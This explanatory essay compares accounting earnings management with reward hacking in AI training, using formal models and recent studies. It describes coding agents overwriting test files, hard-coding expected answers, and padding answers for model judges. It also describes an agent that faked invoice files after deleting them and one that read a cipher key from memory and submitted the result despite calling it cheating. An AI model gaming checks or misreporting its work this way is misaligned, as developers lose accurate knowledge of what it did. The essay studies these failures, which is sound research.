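# When agents improve performance and inflate reported performance at the same time: lessons from accounting for AI training

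## Three ways a reported figure can rise, in a firm and in a training run

In accounting, earnings management is what managers do to move a company's reported profit toward a target. The closest equivalent in artificial intelligence (AI) research is reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in training without doing the task its developers intended. In both cases, someone who cannot watch the work directly bases rewards on a number instead, and then has to work out how much of any rise in that number comes from better work.

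Suppose a manufacturer's annual profit rises from $10 million to $13 million, and a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself) passes 50 of 100 programming tasks before a period of training and 65 after. Both results rise by 30 percent. At the firm, a better production line might account for $1.8 million of the increase. Another $600,000 might come from cancelling research that was worth more than it cost, and the last $600,000 from assuming, without good reason, that more customers will pay their bills. Of the agent's 15 extra passes, nine might be correct programs, three might be programs that work on little besides the tests the agent could see, and three might come from edits to the test file. The shareholders and the developer see only the totals, $13 million and 65 passes.

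The better production line and the nine correct programs are real improvements. They raised the reported figure by raising the outcome that the owner or developer wants. Accounting researchers call the cancelled research *real activities manipulation*, or real earnings management, because it changes actual operations in a way that raises reported profit but not the firm's value. The optimistic assumption about unpaid bills is *accrual manipulation*, which raises reported profit through estimates and timing without changing operations. On the AI side, the programs that fit only the visible tests are *grader-directed output*. The output itself changes, but to fit what the grader rewards rather than what the task needs. The edits to the test file are *measurement tampering*, which is interference with the tests, timer or scoring.

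In the accounting terms, "real" means only that something happened in the business and not just in the ledger. Real activities manipulation does not mean the business has improved, and Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, notes that it can cost a company more in the long run than accrual manipulation.

### Profit, cash and the auditor

Profit is revenue minus the costs of earning it, over a fixed period. The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the US securities regulator, the SEC, compares the income statement to a set of stairs, with sales at the top, a deduction at each step and net profit at the bottom. A separate cash flow statement tracks the money that came in and went out. Profit and cash flow can differ because firms use accrual accounting. Under the conceptual framework of the IFRS Foundation, the organization behind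 the International Financial Reporting Standards, accounts show a transaction's effects in the period when they occur, even if the cash moves in another. Accruals are profit minus cash flow. The Foundation holds that this method gives a better basis for judging performance than cash flow alone, but concedes that financial reports rest largely on estimates and judgment.

A firm whose year ends on December 31 has made goods at a cost of $60,000, and a customer has agreed to take them in January for $100,000, paying on delivery. Under proper accounting, the $40,000 profit belongs to the new year. A manager short of this year's target has two shortcuts. One is to record the sale in December, while the goods are still in the warehouse. The other is to offer the customer 10 percent off for taking delivery before New Year, which brings a genuine sale forward at a lower price.

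| What the manager does | Profit, year 1 | Profit, year 2 | Two-year total | Customer's cash arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers and books the sale in January | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | Year 2 |
| Books it in December, delivers in January (accrual manipulation) | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | Year 2 |
| Discounts it and delivers in December (real activities manipulation) | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | Year 1 |

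Early booking adds nothing over the two years, and the second year starts $40,000 behind. *Detecting Earnings Management* (Dechow, Hutton and colleagues, 2012) states the general rule that whatever managers add to profit through accruals in one period must reverse in another. The discount permanently costs the firm $10,000, and possibly more, since customers who get a discount at one year-end can come to expect it at the next.

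Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, put both kinds of manipulation into one equation. In the year of the manipulation,

reported income = true income + A + R,

where A is the accrual adjustment and R the adjustment to real spending. In the year after,

reported income = true income − A − κR.

The accrual adjustment reverses in full, so a firm that understates its bad debts by $10 this year reports $10 less next year. The real adjustment reduces later sales, and its multiplier κ is above 1 when managers have cut spending that was worth making. In the paper's example, a $100 cut in advertising loses $110 of sales. The model counts real improvement as part of "true income". For simplicity, it assumes that accruals reverse within a single year and that spending was at its best level before managers changed it.

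Besides discounts and easier credit, Roychowdhury examines overproduction and cuts in discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. Overproduction raises reported profit by spreading fixed overhead over more units. A factory with $1 million of fixed overhead that makes and sells 10,000 units charges $100 of overhead to each. If it makes 12,500 units and still sells 10,000, the charge falls to $80 per unit, and the reported cost of the goods sold falls by $200,000. Profit rises accordingly, although the firm has spent cash on 2,500 unsold units and now has to store them.

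An auditor is an outside accountant who examines the statements management prepares. The PCAOB is the board that oversees audits of US public companies. Its general standard, *AS 1000* (2024), requires the auditor to be independent of the firm and to obtain "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. An auditor who finds the goods still in the warehouse can object to the December sale. The discounted sale took place and the books record it correctly, so it involves no misstatement.

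Roychowdhury accepts that price discounts and spending cuts are "possibly optimal" in some circumstances, and counts them as manipulation only when managers go further than their circumstances warrant in order to hit a target. The same December promotion can win a customer who stays for ten years and also give up margin to raise the year-end figure. Sack's *Earnings Management* quotes the attorney Michael Young, who recognized two types of managed earnings, running the business for disciplined growth and deliberately manipulating the accounting, but the promotion fits neither very well.

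The evidence on what follows such actions is mixed too. Al-Shattarat, Hussainey and Al-Shattarat (2022), in *The impact of abnormal real earnings management to meet earnings benchmarks*, studied UK firms from 2009 to 2015. Firms with unusual operating figures that just met a profit benchmark did better afterwards, while those with unusual figures and no benchmark in reach did worse. They interpret this as a sign that managers who expected good results used operations to signal them. But the firms that met their benchmarks may have been healthier to begin with. Either way, an unusual operating figure does not establish harm. *Real earnings management or "just business"* looks for signs, such as restructurings and expected sales growth, that would separate manipulation from ordinary efficiency.

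### Reward, rollouts and the verifier

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In the standard setup, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), an agent acts in an environment. Its *policy* determines how likely it is to take each action given what has happened so far, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) formalizes as taking a prompt and generating a response.

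Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers and includes two tests. The function must return 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 7 for the list 5, 9, 7. The training program samples a group of perhaps eight attempts from the policy, and each complete attempt is a *rollout*. A *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether a response earns reward, then scores the rollouts. For code, the verifier is typically a set of pass/fail unit tests, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). *F-GRPO* (2026) describes a simple scheme in which a correct rollout earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0 or −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make responses like the rewarded ones more likely. The developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*. Throughout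 training, the program writes a *training log*, which records the rewards at each step and, if the developers choose, the rollouts.

Several different rollouts can earn the reward of 1. One solves the task by sorting the list and taking the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length. A second handles only lists of odd length. A third returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 7 for the list 5, 9, 7, and does nothing else. A fourth leaves the function empty and rewrites the test file so that every test passes. The verifier accepts all four, so the algorithm reinforces them all. A *held-out test*, one that the agent neither sees nor earns reward on, would expose the faulty ones. For example, it could check that the function returns 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2.

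Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an experiment around this ambiguity. A model must combine a set of numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, the expression 3 × 5 + 7 works. The model can rewrite both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the test. A separate check against the original problem gives the true reward, which is not used in training. An attempt counts as a hack when it passes the test but fails the separate check. One model learned to change the target to a value it could reach. Another learned to overwrite the test so that it always returned "true".

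That definition applies to single attempts. The first formal definition of reward hacking, from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compares whole policies. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) its average reward under the proxy, the imperfect measure that training uses. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

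J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy ranks π above π′ when the true reward ranks π′ above π. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and leaves out the kitchen, no such reversal occurs. Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the comparison covers every policy, including those that act partly at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant.

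Whether the coding agent's 30 percent gain counts as hacking depends on the definition. Six of the fifteen extra passes are hacks when each attempt is judged separately. But if the checkpoints are compared as whole policies, the later one has both more passes (65 against 50) and more correct programs (59 against 50, if all the early passes were sound), so the two do not form a hackable pair. A third checkpoint with 62 passes, all correct, would form a hackable pair with the later one, since it has fewer passes but more correct programs. Real progress and hacking can therefore occur in the same stretch of training. Skalse and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which true and proxy reward rose together for a while before the true reward collapsed and the proxy kept rising.

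### The two settings side by side

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats the relation between a designer and an AI agent as a case of a problem economists already model, in which an employer pays for several tasks based on an incomplete measure. The table below extends this comparison to the books and the audit, and adds four hard cases.

| In the firm | In AI training | Where the pairing strains |
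|---|---|---|
| Manager | Policy | A manager has purposes; training may only have reinforced a pattern |
| Pay that depends on reported profit | Reward | Pay gives a manager a motive; reward alters the policy itself |
| Books | Score from the verifier | Managers prepare the books; developers write the verifier |
| Auditor | Independent checker, such as a stricter test program | A checker can rescore every stored attempt |
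| Cutting useful research | Overfitting to visible tests (grader-directed output) | The cause may be lack of skill |
| Overproducing | Padding an answer to please a judge (grader-directed output) | Some of the added text may help the reader |
| Booking a sale early | Editing a test (measurement tampering) | The early sale reverses; the edited test need not |
| Recording a sale that never happened | Falsely reporting success | The effect depends on whether the score relies on the report |

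Overfitting is the hardest of the four to classify. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests of single features and held back tests that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests try each type of command separately, and the held-out tests use several in one query. The paper calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs, which is clearly grader-directed output. In other cases, the features worked separately but failed when combined. An agent that lacked the skill to build a whole database would show the same gap, and Zhao and colleagues did find larger gaps among weaker models. The gap is therefore good evidence that the visible score overstates how well the product works, but weaker evidence of the cause. When Khalifa and colleagues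 moved on to ordinary coding problems, they applied a stricter check by having a separate model look for copied test values and hard-coded answers.

Padding becomes possible when the verifier is a language model acting as a judge. If the judge tends to score longer answers higher, training favors length. The extra paragraphs are really in the answer, just as the unsold units are in the warehouse, so nobody has tampered with anything. A single revision may also add both explanation the reader needed and padding. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, includes model judges among the reasons a score can improve while the underlying ability stays uncertain.

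Editing a test is the clearest case of tampering. Leike and colleagues distinguish tampering from "reward gaming", which exploits a flaw in the reward function, because the two need different remedies. Gaming calls for a more accurate reward, while tampering calls for better protection of the software and hardware that compute it. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the distinction imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalize tampering too.

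A false report of success counts as tampering when the score relies on the agent's own account of its work, because the account is then part of the measurement. When independent tests decide the score, a false report may gain nothing. *Tmax* (2026), which trained agents to work in a command-line terminal, describes an agent that accidentally deleted the invoices it was supposed to process. The agent created placeholder files under the old names and wrote the results table by hand, but the attempt scored zero.

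### Where the comparison is weak from the start

Under Roychowdhury's definition, manipulation requires a wish to mislead at least some readers of the accounts. A policy may have no equivalent wish. Some rollouts happened to edit the test and earned reward, so the algorithm made such edits more common. However, models sometimes acknowledge in writing that they are taking a shortcut. Another agent in *Tmax* had to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory. It wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating and that it needed to fix the solution, then submitted the solution anyway. Such text shows that the model can represent the difference between the task and the shortcut, but it is weak evidence of a motive. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies criminology to reward hacking, uses theories of human offending only to decide what to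 measure and test, and does not treat the machines as offenders. The AI terms here likewise depend on what happened to the output or the test, regardless of why it happened.

Another weakness of the comparison is that an inflated test score need not reverse later. In double-entry accounting, recording a sale early lowers a later year's profit. An agent that edits a test can repeat the edit for as long as it has access to the test file, without necessarily lowering a later score. Methods that detect accrual manipulation by waiting for it to reverse therefore have no direct equivalent in training.

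The remaining difference is that AI developers have far more data and can score it again. Firms report once a year or once a quarter, and nobody can run the year again under another manager. In a small experiment, Khalifa and colleagues made five passes over 4,000 problems, which produced 20,000 groups of rollouts. A run of 2,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, produces just over two million scored attempts, which developers can store and rescore. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), an evaluator with a known loophole supplies the reward, and a strict evaluator scores the same submissions without influencing training. An accounting researcher has no second, stricter set of books and must infer the honest figure from other firms and other years.

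## Why one incentive produces both real effort and inflation

A manager whose bonus depends on reported profit earns the same from a dollar of inflated profit as from a dollar of real profit. The easiest way to raise reported profit is usually to combine real improvement with inflation, because each gets harder the more the manager does it. The first savings in a factory are easy to find, and later ones take more work. A slightly optimistic estimate of unpaid bills may pass without comment, while a very optimistic one attracts the auditor's attention. A small model makes this precise and shows what changes the mixture.

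### A manager who can both work and inflate

Let a stand for the real improvement in profit and m for the accrual manipulation. The report shows only their sum, a + m. Pay is β(a + m), where β is the manager's share of each reported dollar. The manager's costs, in effort and risk, are

cost = a²/2 + km²/2 + γam.

Because the terms for effort and inflation are squared, each extra unit of either costs the manager more than the last. A high k means inflation is costly, perhaps because the auditor is strict. The last term covers any interaction between the two activities. If γ is positive, they compete for the manager's time, so doing more of one makes the other harder.

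The manager expands each activity until one more unit costs as much as it pays. For real improvement this happens when a + γm = β, and for manipulation when km + γa = β. Solving the two equations gives

a = β(k − γ)/(k − γ²) and m = β(1 − γ)/(k − γ²).

Both are positive when γ is smaller than 1 and k, provided that k is also larger than γ².

In the simplest case γ is zero, so a = β and m = β/k. With k = 2, a manager with β = 1 produces 1 unit of real improvement and 0.5 of inflation. Doubling β doubles both, and inflation remains a third of the reported gain. For any γ, the ratio of m to a is (1 − γ)/(k − γ), which does not contain β, so raising β increases both in the same proportion. An owner who raises bonuses and then finds twice as much inflation cannot conclude that the bonuses failed, since real improvement may have doubled too.

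The fixed proportion depends on the assumption that the first small step of inflation costs the manager almost nothing. If every unit of inflation instead carries an extra cost of 0.5, such as the discomfort of lying, stronger incentive pay increases inflation's share of the reported gain. With k = 2 and γ = 0, that share is zero at β = 0.5, 20 percent at β = 1 and 27 percent at β = 2.

Making inflation harder changes the mixture in either version. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5 in the original model, increasing k from 2 to 4 cuts m from 0.29 to 0.13 and raises a from 0.86 to 0.93. The manager puts some of the time saved on manipulation into real work. But the reported total falls from 1.14 to 1.07, so an owner who looked only at the report would think the stricter rules had hurt performance.

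Real improvement rises here only because the two activities compete. With γ = 0, real improvement stays at 1 as k increases. With a negative γ, it falls, because each activity makes the other easier. For example, studying the visible tests closely helps a coding agent both write a correct program and copy the expected answers into it. At γ = −0.5, raising k from 2 to 4 cuts manipulation from 0.86 to 0.40 and real improvement from 1.43 to 1.20.

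### How strong the incentive should be

So far β has been fixed, but an owner can choose it. Suppose the owner also pays a salary that just covers the manager's costs, so that the owner's net benefit is a minus those costs. With γ = 0, the best choice is β = k/(k + 1), which is 0.67 when k = 2 and 0.80 when k = 4. The incentive should be weaker when the report is easier to inflate. Some inflation remains even at the best β, because removing all of it would require setting β to zero, which would also eliminate the real improvement.

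This choice can undo some of the effect of stricter rules. Suppose γ = 0.5 and k rises from 0.6 to 1. At k = 0.6, inflation costs the manager very little, so the owner ties little pay to reported profit and sets β at 0.17. At k = 1, the owner raises β to 0.50. Real improvement rises from 0.05 to 0.33, but inflation also rises, from 0.24 to 0.33, even though each unit now costs the manager more.

In *An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation*, Goldman and Slezak (2006) analyze the same tension for pay in company stock. In their model, stock-based pay leads managers to work harder and also to divert the firm's resources into misrepresenting its performance. They also consider the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that tightened corporate reporting rules, and show that policies meant to reduce misrepresentation can increase the upward bias in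 reports or lower the value of the firm. The small model reproduces the larger bias but not the lower value, since the owner in the example above ends up better off. In Goldman and Slezak's model, manipulation uses up the firm's resources, whereas in the small model the manager bears its cost and the owner pays for it only through the salary.

### When the manager has to reach a fixed target

Many bonuses depend on reaching a number, such as last year's profit or the analysts' forecast. Suppose that late in the year it is too late for further real improvement, and reported profit is still D short of the target. The manager can fill the gap with accrual manipulation, m, at a cost of km²/2, or with real activities manipulation, s, such as a cut in useful research, at a cost of cs²/2. Since m + s must equal D, the cheapest combination is the one where the last unit of each costs the same, km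 = cs. This gives

m = cD/(k + c) and s = kD/(k + c).

A higher k reduces m and increases s by the same amount. If the gap is 6, c = 2 and k = 1, the manager uses 4 units of accrual manipulation and 2 of real activities manipulation. If a stricter auditor raises k to 4, the manager uses 2 units of accrual manipulation and 4 of real activities manipulation. The report reaches the target in both cases, but the manager cuts twice as much useful research in the second.

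The switch does not occur when pay is linear and the two methods have separate costs. The manager sets m = β/k and s = β/c, so s does not depend on k. With β = 4, the starting point is the same as before.

| | Accrual manipulation (m) | Real activities manipulation (s) | Total inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap of 6, k = 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Fixed gap of 6, k = 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Linear pay, k = 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
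| Linear pay, k = 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A manager who must reach a target has to make up for each unit of accrual manipulation that the auditor prevents by using some other method. With linear pay, the manager reports less and earns less. If the two methods competed for the same hours, a manager with linear pay would also use the other method somewhat more, but would not have to replace every lost unit of accrual manipulation.

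Stricter auditing can also make the manager give up on the target. Filling the gap of 6 costs the manager 12 under the lenient auditor (k = 1) and 24 under the strict one (k = 4). If the bonus is worth 20, the manager fills the gap under the lenient auditor but does not try under the strict one, so both kinds of manipulation drop to zero. A manager with a gap of 5 would still fill it under the strict auditor, at a cost of about 17. Stricter auditing can therefore push managers who are close to the target into real activities manipulation and stop those further away from manipulating at all.

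If enough time remains, real improvement can also help fill the gap. If its cost is still a²/2, the lowest-cost way to fill a gap of 6 when k = 1 is 2.4 units of real improvement, 2.4 of accrual manipulation and 1.2 of real activities manipulation. Under stricter auditing, with k = 4, the figures are 3.4, 0.9 and 1.7. Stricter auditing therefore increases both real improvement, which is useful, and real activities manipulation, which is harmful, in inverse proportion to their cost coefficients.

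### Pass/fail rewards and graded rewards

A verifier that gives a reward of 1 only if a program passes all ten tests sets a fixed target for each attempt. An agent whose program passes eight gets nothing. If it can no longer edit the test file, it can still get the reward by copying the expected answers for the last two tests into the program. In the model's terms, making measurement tampering harder can increase grader-directed output. A reward of 0.1 per test is closer to linear pay. The program already earns 0.8, and locking the test file does not make the two missing tests worth more.

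Over many tasks, however, the pass/fail reward is also linear, because each additional pass raises the average by the same amount. An agent that cannot easily fake a pass on one problem loses only that problem's reward and does not have to make it up elsewhere. A company's annual target, by contrast, covers all its operations, so a shortfall in one division puts pressure on the others.

A pass/fail reward can also stop creating pressure once every attempt passes, much as a manager who has reached the target has no further reason to inflate this year's profit. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. If all eight rollouts for a prompt pass, none is better than the average, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce on that prompt.

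Unlike the manager in the model, a policy in training does not compare its options. When developers lock a test file, the policy cannot work out that copying answers is now the easiest option and switch to it. Some rollouts must happen to copy answers before the algorithm can reinforce the habit. The model therefore predicts which behavior training will favor, but not how fast the policy will adopt it, or whether it will at all.

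### Hiding the criteria

Economists have studied a related problem, in which an owner rewards several tasks but cannot observe the effort on each. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) builds on Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of it. When two tasks compete for an agent's effort, paying more for one usually draws effort away from the other. One common remedy is to weaken the incentives on every task, even those easy to measure. The problem is worse in the small model because the owner sees only the sum of real improvement and inflation and cannot pay for them separately.

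Ederer and colleagues also assume that only the agent knows which of the two tasks is easier. The owner wants the agent to balance the two, but if the owner announces a linear pay formula in advance, the agent concentrates too heavily on the easier task. In their model, no announced linear formula, or menu of formulas for the agent to choose from, can make the agent work on both tasks whichever one is easier. In one of their practical examples, some US law schools cut the number of full-time students to raise the median test scores that counted in a published ranking.

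Ederer and colleagues propose hiding the weights by having the owner commit to choosing at random between two formulas, one that favors each task. Suppose one formula pays 3 per unit for the first task and 1 for the second, and the other reverses the rates. An agent who does ten units of the first task earns either 30 or 10, while an agent who does five units of each earns 20 under both formulas. The average is the same, but a risk-averse agent prefers the certain 20 and therefore balances the tasks. Agents still want compensation for whatever risk remains. They prove that some transparent contract does better if the agent has no private information, if risk aversion is too weak, or if the owner does not value balance enough.

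The condition on risk aversion limits this method's use in AI training. Standard training raises average reward, and a 50-50 chance of 30 or 10 has the same average as a guaranteed 20. Random weights on two graded scores would therefore not train a policy to balance them.

Hidden pass/fail tests can still help in a different way. Suppose a program contains memorized answers to five of ten possible tests, and the verifier picks two of the ten at random. The program passes only if it contains the answers to both, which happens 22 percent of the time. A correct program always passes, so it has a higher average reward, and risk aversion does not matter. But random selection does not help if the agent can rewrite the scoring file so that every program passes.

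### Whether hacking is inevitable

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* goes further than any of these models by claiming that any optimized agent, however it is trained, will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover. The argument assumes that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that training affects behavior, and that effort is limited.

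The proof gives each dimension an effective weight in the agent's behavior. Let w be the dimension's true value to the developer, r its weight in the reward, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the reward, rather than the developer's aims, drives the agent. The effective weight is λr + (1 − λ)w for a dimension the evaluation measures, but only (1 − λ)w for one it doesn't. The agent therefore shifts effort away from the unmeasured dimensions.

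Suppose a coding agent has ten units of effort to divide between passing tests and writing code that others can maintain. The reward measures only the tests. The developer values the two equally, and quality in each is twice the square root of the effort spent, so the best split for the developer is five units each. If λ is 0.5 and the reward gives tests their true value, passing tests has an effective weight of 1 and maintainability 0.5. The agent then spends eight units on tests and two on maintainability, and the developer gets about 5 percent less value than from the even split.

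The conclusion follows from that way of writing the weights, but not from the four premises alone. The second premise doesn't restrict how the evaluation condenses quality into fewer numbers. Suppose the evaluation reports only the sum of the two qualities. The premise holds, because one number stands for two dimensions. But the developer wants to maximize that same sum, and an agent that maximizes it spends five units on each quality. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the evaluation scores some dimensions separately and gives the rest no weight.

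The paper considers the objection that one overall score could cover everything. It argues that a single number discards most of the information about quality and leaves the agent free to vary its work in any way the score does not measure. Losing that information can slow learning, because the agent cannot tell which part of its work was poor. But the loss does not by itself reward worse work. If the overall score always ranks better work above worse, the agent has nothing to gain from doing worse.

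Scores that good are rare outside tasks that can be checked completely, such as formal proofs, which the paper mentions as a possible exception. Skalse and colleagues' theorem that almost any imperfect proxy is hackable supports this. Some distortion is therefore very likely in open-ended work, though not inevitable, because it depends on the quality of the score.

Even where the result holds, it concerns the distance from an ideal division of effort and does not imply that measured gains are false. If the coding agent's effort grows from ten units to twenty with the same weights, its effort on tests rises from eight units to sixteen and its effort on maintainability from two to four. Quality improves in both, even though nobody measures maintainability, but the division of effort is still distorted. The result also does not show how many accepted programs are hacks, because neglecting maintainability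 is different from passing a test with a wrong program.

A second result in the paper is that checks can cover a smaller share of an agent's quality as the agent gets more tools. Any two tools can interact badly, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools, from 45 pairs with ten tools to 190 with twenty. If each tool and each pair adds one dimension of quality and developers can run five checks per tool, they cover 50 of 55 dimensions with ten tools but only 100 of 210 with twenty. This is a good reason to expect gaps when components are tested one by one. But a test of the final result can catch many bad interactions without a separate check for each pair, so coverage need not fall as quickly as these counts suggest.

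The paper also offers a conjecture, only partly proved, about agents that weaken the evaluation itself. Up to some level of capability, an agent gains most by doing better work on whatever the evaluation measures, but above that level, further work adds so little reward that the agent gains more by making its output harder to assess. This threshold resembles the one in the version of the small model where each unit of inflation carries an extra penalty, so the agent inflates only when the gain is large enough.

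### When the pass rate rises and correct answers fall

These economic models assume the agent settles on the best mixture available. Training reaches a mixture gradually, by reinforcing whatever the verifier accepts, and the final mixture depends on how the policy behaved at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this process for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides the reward. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Accepted correct responses then have probability p(1 − q), the clean pass rate, and hacks have probability pq. The reward depends only on p.

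If p and q change over time, the clean pass rate changes at the rate

(1 − q)·dp/dt − p·dq/dt.

The first term is the gain in correct responses from a higher pass rate. The second is the loss as hacks replace correct responses among those that pass. Correctness falls whenever p·dq/dt exceeds (1 − q)·dp/dt. Moya and colleagues prove that a training run produces two checkpoints, the later with more reward and fewer correct responses, if and only if this inequality holds at some moment in the run. Such a pair is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. The proof assumes that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response, and that training is smooth and noise-free.

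Suppose the pass rate rises from 50 to 80 percent. The outcome depends on how far the hacked share rises from its initial 10 percent.

| | Pass rate (p) | Hacked share (q) | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| End, moderate hacking | 80% | 30% | 56% | 24% |
| End, heavy hacking | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

With moderate hacking, hacks become almost five times as common, but the agent still solves more problems correctly than before. It solves fewer only when the final hacked share exceeds about 44 percent, as it does with heavy hacking. At that threshold, the share of correct responses ends at 45 percent, where it began. A developer would see the same rise in the pass rate in both cases, because the developer cannot infer q from the verifier's scores.

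Correctness can also improve early in a run even if it falls overall. If p and q increase at a steady pace in the case of heavy hacking, the share of correct responses first rises from 45 to 46 percent, while the pass rate climbs to about 59 percent. The share of correct responses then falls to 40 percent. A developer who could measure correctness would do best to stop training less than a third of the way through.

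The hacked share can mislead in the other direction. If the acceptance rate p rises from 50 to 90 percent while the hacked share q falls from 20 to 15 percent, accepted responses become more reliable on average. But hacks grow from 10 to 13.5 percent of all responses because the verifier accepts more responses.

### What makes the hacked share grow

Moya and colleagues also work out when q rises. They divide responses into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones. For each group, they find the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that group more likely. Call these directions G for correct responses, H for hacks and N for rejected responses. The hacked share grows if and only if

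(H − G)·(G − N) + q‖H − G‖² > 0.

They call the second term *hack bias*. The algorithm learns from the responses that the policy produces, so hacks influence the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. The term is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. For example, an agent may learn to read the test file before it writes a program. Reading the file helps the agent write correct programs by making it more likely to return the right type of answer, but it may help the agent even more with copying the expected values. If the agent instead learns an algorithm that solves the problem, leakage is likely to be negative, because the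 update favors correct programs over copied answers.

In a simple case, a prompt has only three possible responses, one of each kind, and the model has a separate adjustable number for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if q is above one half. The more common kind of accepted response displaces the other, so a hack that begins as a tenth of accepted responses would shrink.

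A language model produces all its responses with the same weights, so what it learns from one response changes the others. To see how the starting point matters in such a setting, Moya and colleagues trained policies on contextual bandits, simplified tasks in which an agent sees a situation, chooses one response and immediately receives a reward. The policies started with hacked shares of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. With a starting share of 0.1, reward and correctness rose together. With 0.3, correctness rose at first and then fell while reward kept rising. With 0.5, correctness fell throughout the period they recorded.

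In the run from 0.3, the hacked share rose along with the pass rate, which could not happen in the three-response case. The shared features must have made leakage less negative, relative to hack bias, than it is when every response has its own number. The thresholds are specific to these bandits. Another task, or another way of representing the responses, could turn harmful at a lower hacked share or stay safe at a higher one. But Moya and colleagues found the same rise in reward and fall in correctness in a small language model when the verifier checked only the last two digits of each answer.

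A policy's starting point can affect what it learns, because a hack can earn reward only if the policy produces it. Two policies trained with the same verifier can therefore diverge because one produced more hacks at the beginning. In the model of the manager, those with the same pay and costs choose the same mixture of real effort and inflation, whatever they did last year.

### Habits that spread along with reward

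The same reasoning extends to habits that are neither correct nor incorrect in themselves. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how any trait of a model's responses changes in one training step. Give each response a score s for the trait, and let ω be its new probability divided by its old one. If the score of a given response stays fixed, then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s),

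where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. A trait spreads if the responses that have it become more likely on average, whether or not the trait caused them to earn reward.

Suppose half of an agent's rollouts pass. The agent reads the test file first in 60 percent of the passing rollouts and 20 percent of the failing ones, or 40 percent overall. An update then makes each passing rollout 20 percent more likely and each failing one 20 percent less likely. The share of rollouts in which the agent reads the test file first rises from 40 to 44 percent, although the verifier scores only the final program. The increase is the same whether reading the file led to correct programs or to copied answers.

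Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct 10 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The researchers measured one form of sycophancy, how far a wrong suggestion could shift the model toward it, and found that the equation closely tracked its change during training. This agreement is not very surprising, because the equation is an identity and uses the probabilities after each update. It explains a change after the update has happened and does not predict which traits will covary with reward in a later run.

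Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to separate and measure the training pressures behind such changes. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. If a model is trained with 1,000 updates from a single environment, a trick that works only there can receive all 1,000. If the updates are spread evenly across 100 environments, each local trick can receive only ten, while a habit that pays off everywhere can still receive all 1,000.

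Such habits include working out what the grader will accept, but also reading instructions carefully and checking one's own work. More variety could therefore strengthen both real skill and reward-seeking. The evidence that this kind of training produces reward-seeking is mixed. An earlier experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later checkpoints of one model sided more with whatever they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

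## How accounting researchers estimate the inflated part of profit

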